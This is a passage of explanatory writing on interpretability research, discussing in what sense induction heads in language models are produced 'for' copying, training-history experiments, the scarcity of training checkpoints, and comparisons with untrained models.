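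Biologists often use "for" in the historical sense, with natural selection in place of training. Gradient descent differs from natural selection in that it changes one model rather than a population, and computes which changes would reduce the loss instead of relying on random ones. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that gradient descent is still a form of cumulative selection, and that allowing directed changes does little harm to the concept. Both processes can produce by-products, but researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed, which is rarely possible with evolution.

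Two experiments of this kind support the historical claim for induction heads. Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding the prediction of repeats, and most of the heads failed to form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) left the reward in place but gave models a built-in component for copying. These models copied repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, yet had far fewer induction heads. If induction heads formed for some reason other than copying, the built-in component should have had little effect on their number.

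What a head does on a given input can differ from the reason training produced it. In the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small's induction heads mainly mark a position rather than copy, although training probably produced them because copying helps on other text.

A function can also change over time. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner before it became a toy. Since some heads lose one pattern and acquire another during training, a historical claim about what a head is for should specify a period. Training may have maintained a head for a different effect than the one it rewarded when the head formed. Recent history matters more when training uses weight decay. A pattern that lasts through a long run of such training is probably still useful, unless the rest of the model has merely adapted to it.

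### Working without checkpoints

Most of this history is unavailable for the leading models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release checkpoints from training, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that access to multiple training runs of a large model is rarer still. Aoyama and Wilcox describe Pythia as a rare, and perhaps the only, family of open models with several sizes and checkpoints from early in training. BLOOM's public checkpoints probably begin after the specialised heads have formed. Even Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart for Chen, Luo and Pan, who had to retrain the models.

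Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller open models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to think this can work. An account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, while a description of a finished model applies only to that model's weights. Chen, Luo and Pan found some support for this within the Pythia family. They generated artificial texts based on the patterns that had most influenced the 14-million-parameter model. Adding these texts to the training of the 160-million-parameter model raised its induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, while texts based on the larger model's own influential patterns raised it only to 0.521. Such results can show what kinds of heads to expect in a larger model, but not how any particular head developed.

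Anyone who knows a model's architecture can create an untrained version with random weights and compare it with the trained model, even without checkpoints from training. Biderman and colleagues note that some interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. If a method finds the same structure before and after training, that structure is poor evidence of what the model has learned.
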